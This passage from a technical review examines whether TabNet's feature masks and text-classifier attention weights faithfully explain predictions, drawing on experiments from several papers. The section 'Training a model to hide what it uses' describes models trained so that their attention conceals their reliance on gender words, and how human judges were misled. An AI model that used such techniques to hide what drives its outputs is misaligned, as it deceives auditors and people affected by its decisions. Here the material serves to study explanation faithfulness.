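where $c$ runs over the entries of $d[i]$. The aggregate mask is then

$$M_{\text{agg},j} = \frac{\sum_i \eta[i]\, M_j[i]}{\sum_j \sum_i \eta[i]\, M_j[i]}$$

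Suppose a TabNet model has two steps and three features. The first step has a mask of (1, 0, 0) and activations that sum to 3, and the second has a mask of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and activations that sum to 1. The weighted sum of the masks is (3, 0.5, 0.5), and dividing by 4 gives an aggregate mask of (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). The first feature appears to account for three quarters of the decision.

But these activations still pass through the final layer. Suppose the first step activates only one decision unit, the second step activates only another, and the final layer multiplies the first unit by 0 and the second by 2. The output is then 2, all of it from the second step. The aggregate mask would still be (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), because its formula leaves out the final layer. The R code's function for extracting masks also sums each step's activations without applying the final mapping.

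The final layer can also give a unit a negative coefficient. A step with large activations might therefore lower the applicant's predicted risk, but the aggregate mask would show its features in the same way as features that raised it. If the network has one output per class, the final layer has separate coefficients for each class, but all classes share the same aggregate mask. The bank would therefore give the same importance scores whether someone asked what favoured approval or what favoured denial.

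A simple correction is to weight each step by its contribution to the class's output, which is the dot product of the class's coefficients and the step's activations. The final layer is linear, so these contributions add up exactly to the output, apart from any constant. In the example, they are 0 and 2. They give the right total for each step, with its sign, but do not divide that total among the step's features.

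*Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023), which introduced a different model under the name InterpreTabNet, calculates importance by summing the mask values over steps and examples, without weighting the steps. For a single applicant in the example, the normalized result is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This method does not depend on the size of the activations, but it still assigns half the importance to a feature whose step contributes nothing to the output.

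A zero in the aggregate mask is even weaker evidence than a zero at every step. If all of a step's decision outputs are negative, $\eta[i]$ is zero and the features it selected get no credit from that step. Arık and Pfister consider this correct, because the step adds nothing to the sum. But the step may have added nothing because of those features. Suppose a step selects income for every applicant but adds to the risk only when income is low. For someone with a high income, the step's activations are zero, so the aggregate mask could give income no weight even though a lower income would have raised her risk. A step with no activation still produces $a[i]$, which can determine what the next step selects. In the three-feature example, an earlier step could put all its weight on $x_1$, pass the value to the next selector and have no activation. That step's mask would show $x_1$, but the aggregate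 mask would not.

### Which problems the proposed repairs solve

The participant in the GitHub discussion who raised the example of the 50-year-old proposed binary masks, in which every selected feature has a weight of 1 and the weights need not sum to one. The activations alone would then indicate importance. This would eliminate the rescaling problem, since an age of 50 would enter as 50. The participant had once tried a function that was 0 at 0 and rose very quickly to 1, but it changed little and the gradients became unmanageably large. This single informal trial is weak evidence of how binary masks would perform in general.

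Binary masks would not solve the problem with unselected features, which occurs in the three-feature example even though its masks, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are binary.

Other networks get nearly binary masks by adding noise. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) gives every feature its own gate,

$$g_j = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ 0.5 + \mu_j + \varepsilon_j)\bigr)$$

where a second network computes $\mu_j$ from the input and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise during training. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) uses the same gate with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the noise. If $\mu_j$ is 0, the gate varies widely around 0.5 and the predictor receives an erratic value. If $\mu_j$ is 1.5, the gate stays at 1 unless the noise falls more than two standard deviations below its average. Training therefore has a reason to push gates firmly open or shut. The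 gates also don't share a fixed total, so opening one doesn't shrink the others. However, once the noise is removed after training, a gate can still end up between 0 and 1, and the network that sets the gates can still use features whose own gates are shut.

*ProtoGate* (2023) keeps continuous values in its masks because they are more expressive than binary ones. However, the additional information can include facts about features that the mask appears to exclude.

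*InterpreTabNet*, the 2024 model with sparser masks, also tries to stop the masks of different steps from overlapping. The paper reports that on census data, a TabNet with only two steps used every feature in at least one mask. It attributes the frequent reuse of features across steps to the entropy penalty. InterpreTabNet instead treats each mask as a random choice of one feature. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each feature's probability and picks the feature with the highest result, using a smooth approximation so that the model can still be trained. An extra loss term rewards differences between the masks of different steps.

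The resulting masks are easier to read. When the developers asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning which figure was best for determining the important features, 13 chose InterpreTabNet's and 3 chose TabNet's. The students judged figures, so the survey measured plausibility. InterpreTabNet's developers write that an intrinsically interpretable model is "(definitionally) faithful to its underlying decision rule", but the three-feature example contradicts this. Each of its two masks highlights exactly one feature, as InterpreTabNet's are meant to, and neither shows the feature that determined the choice.

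The zeros are reliable only if the model restricts what the selector receives. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes models that choose features one at a time and give both the selector and the predictor only the features chosen so far. In the three-feature example, such a selector would have to select $x_1$ before using it to decide between $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the final selection would be either $x_1$ and $x_2$ or $x_1$ and $x_3$. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) develops a procedure of this kind, which at each step either stops or adds one feature. It conjectures that every selection method without leakage is equivalent to such a procedure if every combination of feature values can occur.

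The restriction has a drawback, much the same as the GitHub user's objection to TabNet's later selectors. The first choice cannot depend on the applicant, because the selector has not yet received any information about her. If debt matters only for applicants with unusual postcodes, the model has to select the postcode before it can identify those applicants.

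## Whether TabNet's masks find the features that matter

In the three-feature example, TabNet's mask did not show the feature that decided between the other two, but the weights were hand-picked, and a trained model might behave better. The main evidence on trained models is still Arık and Pfister's own 2021 work, and the best of it comes from synthetic data for which they knew the relevant features.

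### Six datasets with known answers

Each example in these datasets has eleven features, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{U})$, and each dataset has its own formula for $U$. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, use the same datasets and give the formulas:

| Dataset | $U$ |
|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1 X_2$ |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4$ |
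| Syn3 | $-10\sin(0.2X_7) + \lvert X_8\rvert + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}} - 2.4$ |
| Syn4 | Syn1's formula if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn2's |
| Syn5 | Syn1's formula if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3's |
| Syn6 | Syn2's formula if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3's |

Suppose a Syn4 example has $X_1$ and $X_2$ both equal to 2 and $X_3$ to $X_6$ all equal to 0. If $X_{11}$ is negative, $U$ is 4 and the label is 1 with probability about 0.02. If $X_{11}$ is positive, $U$ is −4 and the probability is about 0.98. $X_{11}$ is a control-flow feature, like postcode in the loan model.

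These datasets are unusually good for testing masks because their features are independent. No feature can replace another, so a model that predicts Syn4 as well as the data allow must use $X_{11}$ somewhere.

### What the test scores measure

Arık and Pfister trained TabNet on 10,000 examples of each dataset and reported the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because the labels are partly random, even a model that used the exact formula would have an AUC below 1.

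| Dataset | Network given all features | Network given relevant features only | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0.578 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| Syn2 | 0.789 | 0.873 | 0.892 |
| Syn3 | 0.854 | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| Syn4 | 0.558 | 0.774 | 0.776 |
| Syn5 | 0.662 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| Syn6 | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.878 |

TabNet copes well with irrelevant features, but its AUC can't establish that the masks are responsible. The AUC depends only on the predictions, and a network can ignore a feature through its later coefficients as well as through its mask. On Syn2, TabNet's AUC was 0.019 higher than that of a comparison network given exactly the four features in the formula. No selection could improve on those four, so something other than selection must explain the gap.

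For Syn4 to Syn6, the comparison network received every feature that matters for at least one example. Arık and Pfister conclude that TabNet improves on this network by leaving out features that are redundant for a particular example. The improvement is clear only on Syn6. On Syn4 it is 0.002, which is less than the standard deviation of TabNet's score, 0.017.

A method can also score well while its masks miss $X_{11}$. Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE, a selection method with scores close to TabNet's, marked $X_{11}$ as important in only about 51% of cases. *DIWIFT* (2022) reports that TabNet was the best existing method in its comparison, though well behind the paper's own method on a dataset where the number of influential features varied. One competitor in that comparison used every feature, so the comparison presumably measured prediction too.

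### Masks from a thousand times more data

Arık and Pfister also printed heat maps of the masks for Syn2 and Syn4. On Syn2, the aggregate mask had almost no weight outside $X_3$ to $X_6$. On Syn4, one mask focused on $X_{11}$, the control-flow feature, and the irrelevant features had almost no weight. The Syn4 result is the paper's strongest evidence that a trained TabNet's masks can show a control-flow feature.

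The claim about Syn4 is weaker than it sounds because it counts only $X_7$ to $X_{10}$ as irrelevant. When $X_{11}$ is negative, $X_3$ to $X_6$ are irrelevant too, but a mask with weight on them would still fit the claim. The paper doesn't report how often the masks picked the right group or included $X_{11}$.

The heat maps and the scores also come from different models. A footnote explains that the models in the heat maps trained on 10 million examples "as we obtain sharper selection masks", and the appendix gives other differences:

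| | Models behind the scores | Models behind the heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Examples per step | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1,200 | 15 |
| Size of each step's two outputs | 16 | 32 |
| Entropy penalty, Syn2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Entropy penalty, Syn4 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The models with sharper masks used a weaker entropy penalty, so the sharpness probably came from the extra data, although the larger networks may have helped. Few users have that much data. Arık and Pfister checked feature importance on two real datasets, which contain about 32,600 and 8,100 examples.

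*InterpreTabNet*, the 2024 variant with sparser masks, shows TabNet's masks after training on 10,000 examples. It reports low weights on Syn2's four relevant features and attributes them to uncertainty about the ground truth. But Syn2's formula treats these features identically, and a mask's weights must sum to one, so 0.25 on each would be a good mask, even though it would look dim beside one with all its weight on a single feature.

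The paper also probably mislabels the dataset that these masks describe. It calls the dataset Syn3 and prints the AUCs for Syn3, but the features it counts as relevant are those of Syn2. If the label is right, the masks that the paper praises highlight four irrelevant features.

### Odour, age and other expected answers

Real datasets don't come with a list of the features that matter, so Arık and Pfister compared TabNet's importance scores with earlier findings. In one task, predicting whether a mushroom is edible, a model can get more than 98.5% of cases right from odour alone. TabNet got all of them right and assigned odour 43% of the importance, while LIME and two gradient-based methods assigned it less than 30%.

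The higher figure isn't necessarily more faithful. The figures for the other methods come from a 2019 paper, so they presumably describe a different network, which may have relied less on odour. There is also no correct percentage, and someone who thought importance should follow accuracy might expect odour to get far more than 43%. Odour's usefulness for classifying mushrooms doesn't show how much this particular network relies on it.

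The other check used the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Arık and Pfister ranked 12 features by TabNet's importance scores and called the result consistent with rankings from well-known methods, including SHAP and XGBoost, a popular system of decision trees. But those rankings vary a great deal. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, later ranked 14 features of the same data with several methods, two of which appear in the last columns here:

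| Feature | TabNet | SHAP | XGBoost | SHAP (2024) | XGBoost (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Marital status | 9 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Relationship | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Hours per week | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Capital loss | 4 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Over all 12 features in the TabNet paper, Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.48 between TabNet and SHAP, 0.52 between TabNet and XGBoost, and 0.36 between SHAP and XGBoost. The two reference rankings are therefore each closer to TabNet's than to each other. XGBoost ranks age first in one paper and sixth in the other, possibly because the software offers several measures of importance, such as how often the trees split on a feature and how much those splits improve the predictions.

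More disagreement wouldn't have shown that TabNet's masks were wrong, either. Arık and Pfister note that one can guess a person's gender from the relationship column, which has values such as "husband" and "wife". The same values reveal marital status, so one network could rely on the relationship column and another on the marital status column. Faithful explanations of the two networks would then differ.

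A ranking over a whole dataset also hides errors in individual explanations. A method that used the average mask for every person would produce the same ranking as the real masks, even if it explained most individual predictions badly.

In one check, Arık and Pfister plotted the network's internal representations of people in two dimensions and found that age groups were clearly separate, which fits with age being the top feature. This is evidence that the network retains information about age, but not that age affects the predictions more than any other feature does.

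### Making the masks sparser

*InterpreTabNet* describes TabNet's masks as often dense on real data. Users could raise TabNet's entropy penalty to make the masks sparser, but this can reduce accuracy. On forest cover data, Arık and Pfister measured an accuracy of 96.50% with no penalty, 96.99% with a penalty of 0.0001 and 93.87% with a penalty of 0.01.

InterpreTabNet replaces sparsemax with a Gumbel-softmax, a noisy choice of one feature per step. Its developers set the size of the reward for differences between steps by searching for readable masks. By default, a mask passes if two or three features each hold about 20% to 25% of the importance. Among the settings that produce enough passing masks, the search keeps the most accurate. The final masks are therefore readable partly because the search rejected settings that produced too few readable ones.

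Over 20 training runs, average accuracy was higher than TabNet's on four of seven datasets and lower on the other three. The largest drops were on the mushroom dataset, from 99.94% to 96.62%, and on the dataset of customers leaving a telephone company, from 76.22% to 72.96%.

On the mushroom dataset, InterpreTabNet was less accurate than a rule based on odour alone. Three of its four masks highlighted odour, but three also highlighted veil type. Every mushroom in the dataset has the same veil type, so that feature cannot distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. A step that contributes nothing to the prediction may put weight on veil type only because each mask's weights must sum to one.

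The developers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarise the masks in words. GPT-4 wrote that veil type seemed to play a crucial role in telling the mushrooms apart. For the Higgs dataset, where the task is to recognise collisions that produced a Higgs boson, it explained the physics behind the masks just as fluently, although the model was right only 53% of the time on a two-way choice.

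The paper's quantitative test of faithfulness is again the AUC on the six synthetic datasets. InterpreTabNet scored higher than TabNet on five of them, by at most 0.014. The paper also splits the census data by sex and finds that the first mask highlights occupation and capital gains for men, but age, education and marital status for women. It treats the small overlap as a sign of robustness, though it could have argued the same from a large overlap. These checks measure accuracy and readability, but they don't test faithfulness, because none of them changes a feature to see whether the prediction responds as the mask suggests.

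### Whether retraining gives the same masks

*Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, the 2023 paper on the other InterpreTabNet, measures stability. Its main dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted. The researchers took random subsets of 2,333, 5,000 and 10,000 training examples and trained nine models at each size. For every pair of models, they computed the correlation between the two models' total mask weights across features.

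Their score, InterpreStability, sorts the correlations into bands. Those below 0.3 count as 0.2, those from 0.3 to 0.5 as 0.4, those from 0.5 to 0.7 as 0.6, and those from 0.7 to 0.9 as 0.8. For TabNet with 10,000 examples, the shares in these bands were 6.67%, 17.78%, 48.89% and 26.67%, which gives

$$0.0667 \times 0.2 + 0.1778 \times 0.4 + 0.4889 \times 0.6 + 0.2667 \times 0.8 \approx 0.59$$

| Training examples | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (2023) |
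|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With 5,000 examples, a third of the correlations between TabNet models were below 0.3, and no correlation reached 0.9 at any dataset size. A bank that retrained its model could therefore give applicants quite different reasons, even if most decisions stayed the same.

How stable masks are doesn't determine whether they are faithful. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the bills and payments of consecutive months in this credit data are highly correlated, so two equally accurate models could rely on different months. A selector that always gave the same fixed weights would get a perfect stability score, regardless of how much the predictor used each feature.

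The 2023 model is more stable than TabNet at all three sizes, but it's unclear why. It replaces sparsemax with entmax, adds layers to the selector and changes the activation function. The paper credits the added layers, but its stability results compare only the complete models. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, the new model scored 0.98 and a random forest scored 0.99. The paper gives no TabNet score for that comparison.

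### Removing the features with the most weight

Raieli and colleagues ran a deletion test on sTabNet, a network that restricts which features each unit in its first hidden layer can combine. Despite its name, sTabNet is not a version of TabNet, and its attention weights come from softmax rather than sparsemax. The test data had 1,000 examples in six classes, with 10 informative features and 90 noise features.

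The researchers averaged the weights over ten models, removed the feature with the highest average, retrained the network and repeated the process. Accuracy fell sharply as they removed the highly weighted features. They also removed features in the opposite order and concluded that low weights identified the noise. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the accuracies in the text.

This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a survey or a stability score does. But like ROAR, it retrains the network after each deletion, so its results reflect the data more than the original network. It also averages over ten models, so it doesn't check the explanation of any single prediction. And it provides little evidence that TabNet's masks are faithful, because TabNet computes them differently and has the most trouble with control-flow features, which the test did not isolate.

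### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A search of preprints found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that compares TabNet's masks with known relevant features, deletes the features they highlight, or checks the masks across training runs. The search was narrow, so such tests may exist, particularly in medical journals.

Recent work applies suitable tests to other models. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) hides a few informative features among many uninformative ones, ranks all the features by the model's attention scores, and measures the share of informative ones near the top. Ellinson and colleagues use the six synthetic datasets to measure the share of relevant features that each method selects, the share of its selections that are irrelevant, and how often it selects $X_{11}$. They cite TabNet but leave it out of their comparison.

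The same measures would work for TabNet. In a Syn4 example with a negative $X_{11}$, the relevant features are $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_{11}$. If the masks give weight only to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ across all steps, they have found two of the three relevant features, and one of their three selections is wrong. Repeating this count over the test set, for models trained on 10,000 examples, would show whether the heat maps are typical of the models that produced the scores.

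A simpler test would be to look directly for a hidden influence. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* proves that a selection leaks no information about the unselected features or the label only if changing them never changes the probability of that selection. One counterexample is therefore enough to show a leak. For TabNet, this could be two Syn4 examples that differ only in $X_{11}$ and get different selections, at least one of which gives $X_{11}$ no weight.

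## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Researchers have tested attention weights in text classifiers far more thoroughly than TabNet's masks. Most of the early tests used softmax attention, which gives every word some weight, so researchers disputed whether larger weights mark the words that matter. Jain and Wallace started this dispute in 2019. Their main models had a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. Attention took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

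On IMDb film reviews, attention weights had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Among the classification tasks, the lowest correlations with gradients were 0.08 and 0.13, for the two classes of internet posts about hockey and baseball. The highest was 0.47, for hospital records in a task about diabetes. Jain and Wallace call these correlations weak, but admit that it is subjective how strong they should be.

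### Different weights, same output

In their second experiment, they kept a trained model's word vectors and final layer but replaced the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

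One review included the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many such cases in all their datasets, even where a single word originally had a very high weight.

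The arithmetic of a two-class model makes this easy. Its output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha_i$ is the weight on word $i$, and $s_i$ is the score the final layer would give that word's vector alone. The prediction depends on a single weighted average. A review of average length has 179 weights. Requiring them to sum to one and to keep the same average still leaves at least 177 independent ways to change them.

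How much the output changes also depends on the encoder. Suppose a model reads "what a dull film" with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. If each vector contains only its own word, $s$ might be −6.5 for "dull" and 0 for the rest. The probability of a positive review is then 0.01, and swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" raises it to 0.34. But a BiLSTM can spread the negative sentiment over all four vectors, so $s$ might be −4.4, −4.5, −4.6 and −4.5. The probability is then 0.01 both before and after the swap. "Dull" could be the reason for the negative prediction in both models, and the original weights highlight it, but the second model would fail the shuffling test.

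### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, which was whether the weights rank the encoded vectors correctly, whatever information those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models used a single layer of attention over all the words. Others used attention over words and then over sentences, and for these the test set sentence weights to zero.

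Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. The exceptions were mostly near ties. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, for 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, although a typical text had only about 4 to 16 sentences.

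Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. This test detects only sentences that are necessary for the classification, so it can miss these.

They then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, using four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. A good ranking should need few removals. The attention order usually needed fewer than the random order, but in every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. For some combinations of model and order, at least half the texts kept their original class until all or nearly all of the weights were removed.

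The comparison favours gradients in one respect. A gradient has a sign, so removing items in gradient order starts with those that support the decision. An attention weight is positive whether the item supports or opposes the decision, so removing the items with the largest weights first may remove evidence for another class and make the model more confident in its original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that high weights might instead mark items that push towards any class. On that reading, their result counts against treating a heatmap as a list of reasons for the decision, but the weights could still show which items strongly influenced it in some direction.

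### Encoders and tasks where the weights did better

Both papers found that attention was a better guide when the encoder mixed less information between words. Jain and Wallace also trained models that process each word's vector separately before averaging. The correlations between attention and gradients rose on every dataset:

| Task | BiLSTM encoder | No mixing between words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
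| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

The ranges cover the different classes. Correlations with leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average. This is also the best evidence against blaming the low BiLSTM correlations on noise from irrelevant words, because both encoders process the same irrelevant words.

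Serrano and Smith compared recurrent encoders with convolutional ones, which mix in at most two neighbours on each side, and with no encoder at all. With less mixing, decisions flipped after far fewer removals. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better, though the product of the two often did better still. The simpler models were less accurate. Among models with one layer of attention, dropping the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

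The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. When Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction considerably. They think this is because a few words in the record are very reliable signs of the disease, and the model relies on them to make the prediction. For patients without diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. This makes sense if no particular word indicates the absence of the disease.

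In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks where the answer depends on a single segment of the input. They found that even on these tasks, training can produce attention models that are accurate but not interpretable.

### From alternative weights to "not an explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. It has four steps, and each has an answer:

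1. *People who see a heatmap take the highlighted words to be responsible for the prediction.* Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that this is only one sense of "explanation". If a plausible account is enough, people have to judge it, and Jain and Wallace did not ask any. This reply is no help to someone who needs a faithful account, such as the loan applicant.
2. *Very different weights would have given nearly the same output.* This is true of the final layer in isolation, but the parameters that compute attention trained together with the rest of the network, and the network did not produce those weights. Jain and Wallace searched separately for each text and never showed that one model could produce such weights across a dataset. They concede that the attention module might rate them as unlikely.
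3. *The alternative weights are therefore an equally good explanation.* This is the weakest step. The alternatives can't be faithful, because the model computed its prediction with the original weights.
4. *"Waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, so neither heatmap is reliable.* Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention offers an explanation, not the only one. A review with two damning sentences may have two sufficient reasons for a negative prediction. Jain and Wallace accept that this is possible, but think a model should then highlight both.

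The experiment refutes the claim that the model reached its prediction because it weighted the words in that way. It does not show whether the highlighted words were enough to produce the prediction. The correlations and removal tests are better evidence against attention as an explanation, since they are based on the weights the model actually used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran their own tests with BiLSTM models. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by forcing equal weights on every word. On the two news tasks, this lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks. If a model does equally well without learned weights, shuffling those weights is unlikely to change its predictions much. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between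 runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less unusual.

In their main test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one such model had an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a model with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 of 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. They conclude that alternative weights exist for some tasks but are harder to find than the earlier search suggested. The IMDb result still partly supports Jain and Wallace's worry, because two equally accurate models could have very different heatmaps. But each heatmap could be faithful to its own model.

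Finally, they used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The weights stayed frozen while this network trained, except in one version that learned its own. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
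| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly point to useful words, because they help a different network. On three of the four tasks the adversary's weights do not, although its own predictions on IMDb were as good as the original's. But this test measures usefulness, so faithful weights could fail it. If the adversary stored the sentiment of "dull" in the vector for "film" and put its attention there, its weights would correctly describe where its information was, but they would mislead a network that has only the word "film" at that position. Like deletion with retraining, the test provides more information about the words in the dataset than about the model that produced the weights.

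Treviso and Martins obtained a similar result in 2020. They gave a simple classifier a few words and used it to predict the original model's output. Words chosen by attention worked better than words chosen by gradients or erasure. Results with people have been less favourable. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and still concluded that attention-based explanations were unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance.

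### Training a model to hide what it uses

An auditor can't rely on attention weights if a developer can train a model so that its weights hide which words it uses, even if the weights of ordinary models are informative. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, penalised models during training for putting attention weight on chosen words. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, and the chosen words were gender indicators such as "Ms." and "she". The researchers had skewed the data so that gender helped predict the profession.

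These are the results for BiLSTM models under the stronger of two penalties. Attention means the share of weight on the chosen words.

| Task | Accuracy without the words (%) | Ordinary model: accuracy, attention (%) | Penalised model: accuracy, attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3 | 96.4, 50.3 | 96.7, below 0.01 |
| Gender, from pronouns | 63.3 | 100, 96.8 | 100, below 0.01 |
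| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | 49.1 | 76.9, 77.7 | 61.0, 0.07 |
| Admission, from reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5, 4.9 | 74.2, below 0.01 |

The gender task is the clearest case. The penalised model gave the pronouns almost no weight but still got every example right, which it could not have done without them. The result for reference letters is much weaker evidence. The penalised model did no better on that task than a model that never received the chosen words (the applicant's rank and percentile), so it may have stopped using them. On the sentiment task, the BiLSTM lost accuracy, but BERT, a larger transformer model from Google, stayed above 90% accuracy with almost no attention on the review.

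Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models got around the penalty. A BiLSTM can move information into the vectors of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model with no encoder fell to about 50%, so it still depended on the pronouns' own vectors. It had made those vectors much larger to compensate for their tiny weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

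Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 for the originals. Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored only 1.00, because it tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word. The study was small, but the participants agreed almost perfectly.

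These models show that low attention on a word is poor evidence that a model doesn't use it, particularly if the auditor doesn't know how the developer trained the model. But because they were deliberately built to have misleading attention weights, they don't establish how often the weights hide a word's influence after ordinary training.

### Attention as attribution in 2025 and 2026

The best theoretical case for attention concerns a model with no encoder, the kind that did well in 2019. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analyse one layer of softmax attention over word vectors in a two-class task. They measure a word's importance by its signed frequency, which is the number of times it occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative texts, divided by the total number of words. In ten reviews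 of five words each, a word that occurs three times in positive reviews and once in a negative one scores 2/50, or 0.04. A single training step moves each word's vector along the output layer's weight vector by an amount roughly proportional to this score.

Wu and colleagues then freeze the word vectors and train only the query, the vector that attention compares with each word. They assume that every text contains exactly one word that occurs only in texts of its class, and all its other words are equally common in both classes. The query grows without limit, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring words. If the query's direction settles, those words include the class-specific word in every text. They may also include irrelevant words, unless a further condition holds.

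The proof requires extremely long word vectors, with more than $10^{121}$ entries for 100 ten-word texts. Two-layer models that Wu and colleagues trained on IMDb and Yelp reviews did not meet the proof's conditions but showed a similar pattern, so the mechanism probably applies more generally.

In language models with many layers and heads, the case for reading the weights directly is weaker. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) had already asked why anyone would use attention to find important words when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. One answer is cost. A language model computes its attention weights anyway, whereas measuring the effect of deletions requires running the model again for each one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore use attention to predict what deletions would do. The score for a piece of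 text $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$ while the model writes its answer. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ come from deleting random parts of training examples and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability.

The coefficients matter because heads do different things. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the match report that the answer mentioned, and two others attended to apparently unrelated passages. Averaging the heads gives quite inaccurate scores for some models. With learned coefficients, the scores were about as good as those of methods that make many deletions for every new example. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the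 same idea to regions of an image, using up to 1,152 heads as separate features. Both methods rely on deletions to interpret the attention weights.

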